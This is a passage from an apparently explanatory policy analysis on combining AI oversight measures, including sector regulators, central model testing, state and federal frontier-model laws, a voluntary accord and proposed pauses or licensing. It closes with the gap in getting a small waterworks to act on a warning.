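Sector regulators, a central testing body and duties on developers can be combined if each serves a different purpose. In the earlier example of one AI agent at three operators, the law could require the software company to report its update, and the central body could test the new model and send the results to all three regulators. Each regulator would then decide what the agent could safely control. The EU already combines duties on makers with separate supervision of operators.

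State and federal duties can also be compatible, since all three state laws let a developer meet some requirements by following an equivalent federal standard. According to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, California and New York allow this only for incident reporting. Illinois's version is broader, but the federal standard must also match its rules on risk assessment and independent audits. Trahan's floor would leave stricter state laws in place, while a full federal ban on such laws would remove them.

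The accord is compatible with most of these laws. A company that already has an outside auditor and a board committee should find it easier to comply with Illinois's audit rule. Companies could continue to share secrets voluntarily while being required to report serious incidents, provided the law protected what they disclosed early.

Other combinations conflict. The Sanders–Casar pause would stop the development that the administration wants to speed up, and a compulsory licence would contradict the administration's promise to keep reviews voluntary. A new department could coexist with sector regulators, but only if Congress specified who decides when the department has approved a model that a regulator considers unsafe for a particular plant.

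None of the combinations would protect the small waterworks unless someone also had the power to make it act on a warning. Congress could give the EPA that power, or the state could use its own, without waiting for agreement on how to regulate frontier models.
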